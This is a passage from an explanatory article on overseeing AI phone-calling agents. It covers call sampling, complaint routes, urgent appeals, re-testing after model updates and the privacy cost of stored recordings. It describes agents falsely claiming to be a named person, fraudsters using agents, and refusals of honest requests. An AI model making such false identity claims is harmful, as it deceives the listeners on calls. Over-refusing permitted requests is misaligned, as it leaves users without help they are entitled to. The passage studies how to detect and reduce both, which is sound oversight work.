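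When an agent blocks a request, it should therefore offer an alternative before the user faces a penalty. Elena's request for hotel money would probably trip this filter, and the agent could again offer her a call that discloses it is an AI and includes a callback. Suppose 95% of honest users accept this offer and 95% of fraudsters don't. About 94 fraudsters and 100 honest users would turn it down, so nearly half of the remaining cases would be fraudsters worth a reviewer's time. About five fraudsters would still get a call, but the grandfather would know he was talking to an AI and would have been told to check the request.

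### Checking real calls

Developers can test only the situations they think of, so they also need to watch what happens after release. OpenAI applies the same monitoring, review and enforcement systems to GPT-Live as to its text models, partly to measure how common abuse is. At launch, it also announced longer-term monitoring focused on emotional reliance. Providers of calling agents have equally good reason to track identity claims over time.

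A random sample of calls will usually miss rare problems. If the agent makes a false identity claim in one call out of 10,000, reviewers who listen to 1,000 random calls have only about a 10% chance of hearing one. They should also review suspicious calls, such as calls to private numbers in which money is mentioned, or calls in which the listener asks who is speaking. They still need the random sample to estimate how many false claims occur in calls that don't look suspicious. Suppose software flags 5,000 of 100,000 calls, and reviewers find 10 false claims in 500 flagged calls and 1 in 500 calls chosen at random from the rest. That suggests about 100 false claims among the flagged calls and 190 among the others. The second estimate is very uncertain because it rests on a single call, but the software may be missing most of the false claims.

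Complaints can reveal calls that nobody flagged. The listener is the person most likely to have a complaint, but may not have an account with the provider or know which company's agent called. The agent can help by naming the service when asked and giving a web page or phone number for complaints. The provider can then find the call using the listener's number and the time of the call. If the listener has a recording, a watermark may identify the company, and OpenAI now lets organisations build its watermark check into their own software. But a low number of complaints is poor evidence that the agent is honest, because a recruiter who wrongly believes she spoke to Dana has no reason to complain.

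Users whose requests the agent refused should be able to appeal. Elena needs a hotel room by midnight, so an answer in three working days is useless to her. The provider should reserve quick human review for urgent cases and let reviewers allow one specific call without lifting other restrictions. Counting how often reviewers reverse refusals helps to find over-refusal, but people who appeal aren't typical of everyone refused, because many others will give up and make the call themselves. Fraudsters can appeal too, and reviewers may check less carefully after approving fifty honest requests in a row.

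The provider should also rerun its simulated calls whenever it changes the voice model, the second model or the instructions. OpenAI said at launch that it would keep updating the model behind GPT-Live, so the system that users talk to can change even when the voice model doesn't. In Presence, OpenAI's coding agent Codex suggests changes based on real sessions, and the customer's team can test each one against the live version before approving it. For a calling agent, that comparison should include the false-claim calls even when the change seems unrelated. An instruction to sound warmer, for example, could easily make the agent less likely to interrupt a friendly conversation to say that it isn't Maria.

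### The privacy cost of keeping audio

Most of this monitoring works better if the provider keeps recordings, but keeping them is risky. OpenAI took its production prompts from users who had opted in, but a recorded phone call also includes the clerk, the recruiter or Maria's mother, who never saw the opt-in setting. Cloning a voice takes only a short sample, so anyone who stole an archive of calls could clone many people's voices.

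A provider can avoid storing much of the audio by having software compare the agent's voice with its assigned preset during the call and keep only the result. The software can also log when the agent disclosed that it was an AI and whether the listener asked who was speaking. The provider could then delete most recordings within days, keeping only a small random sample and any calls that drew complaints for longer. The random sample would require both the user's and the listener's agreement, and calls with people who agree may differ from calls with people who refuse.

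Early deletion makes some frauds harder to investigate. If Dana finds out three months later that someone gave Leo a reference in her name, the log may show that his agent took a call from the recruiter and made no disclosure. It won't show what the agent said about Leo, and the recruiter may no longer remember.
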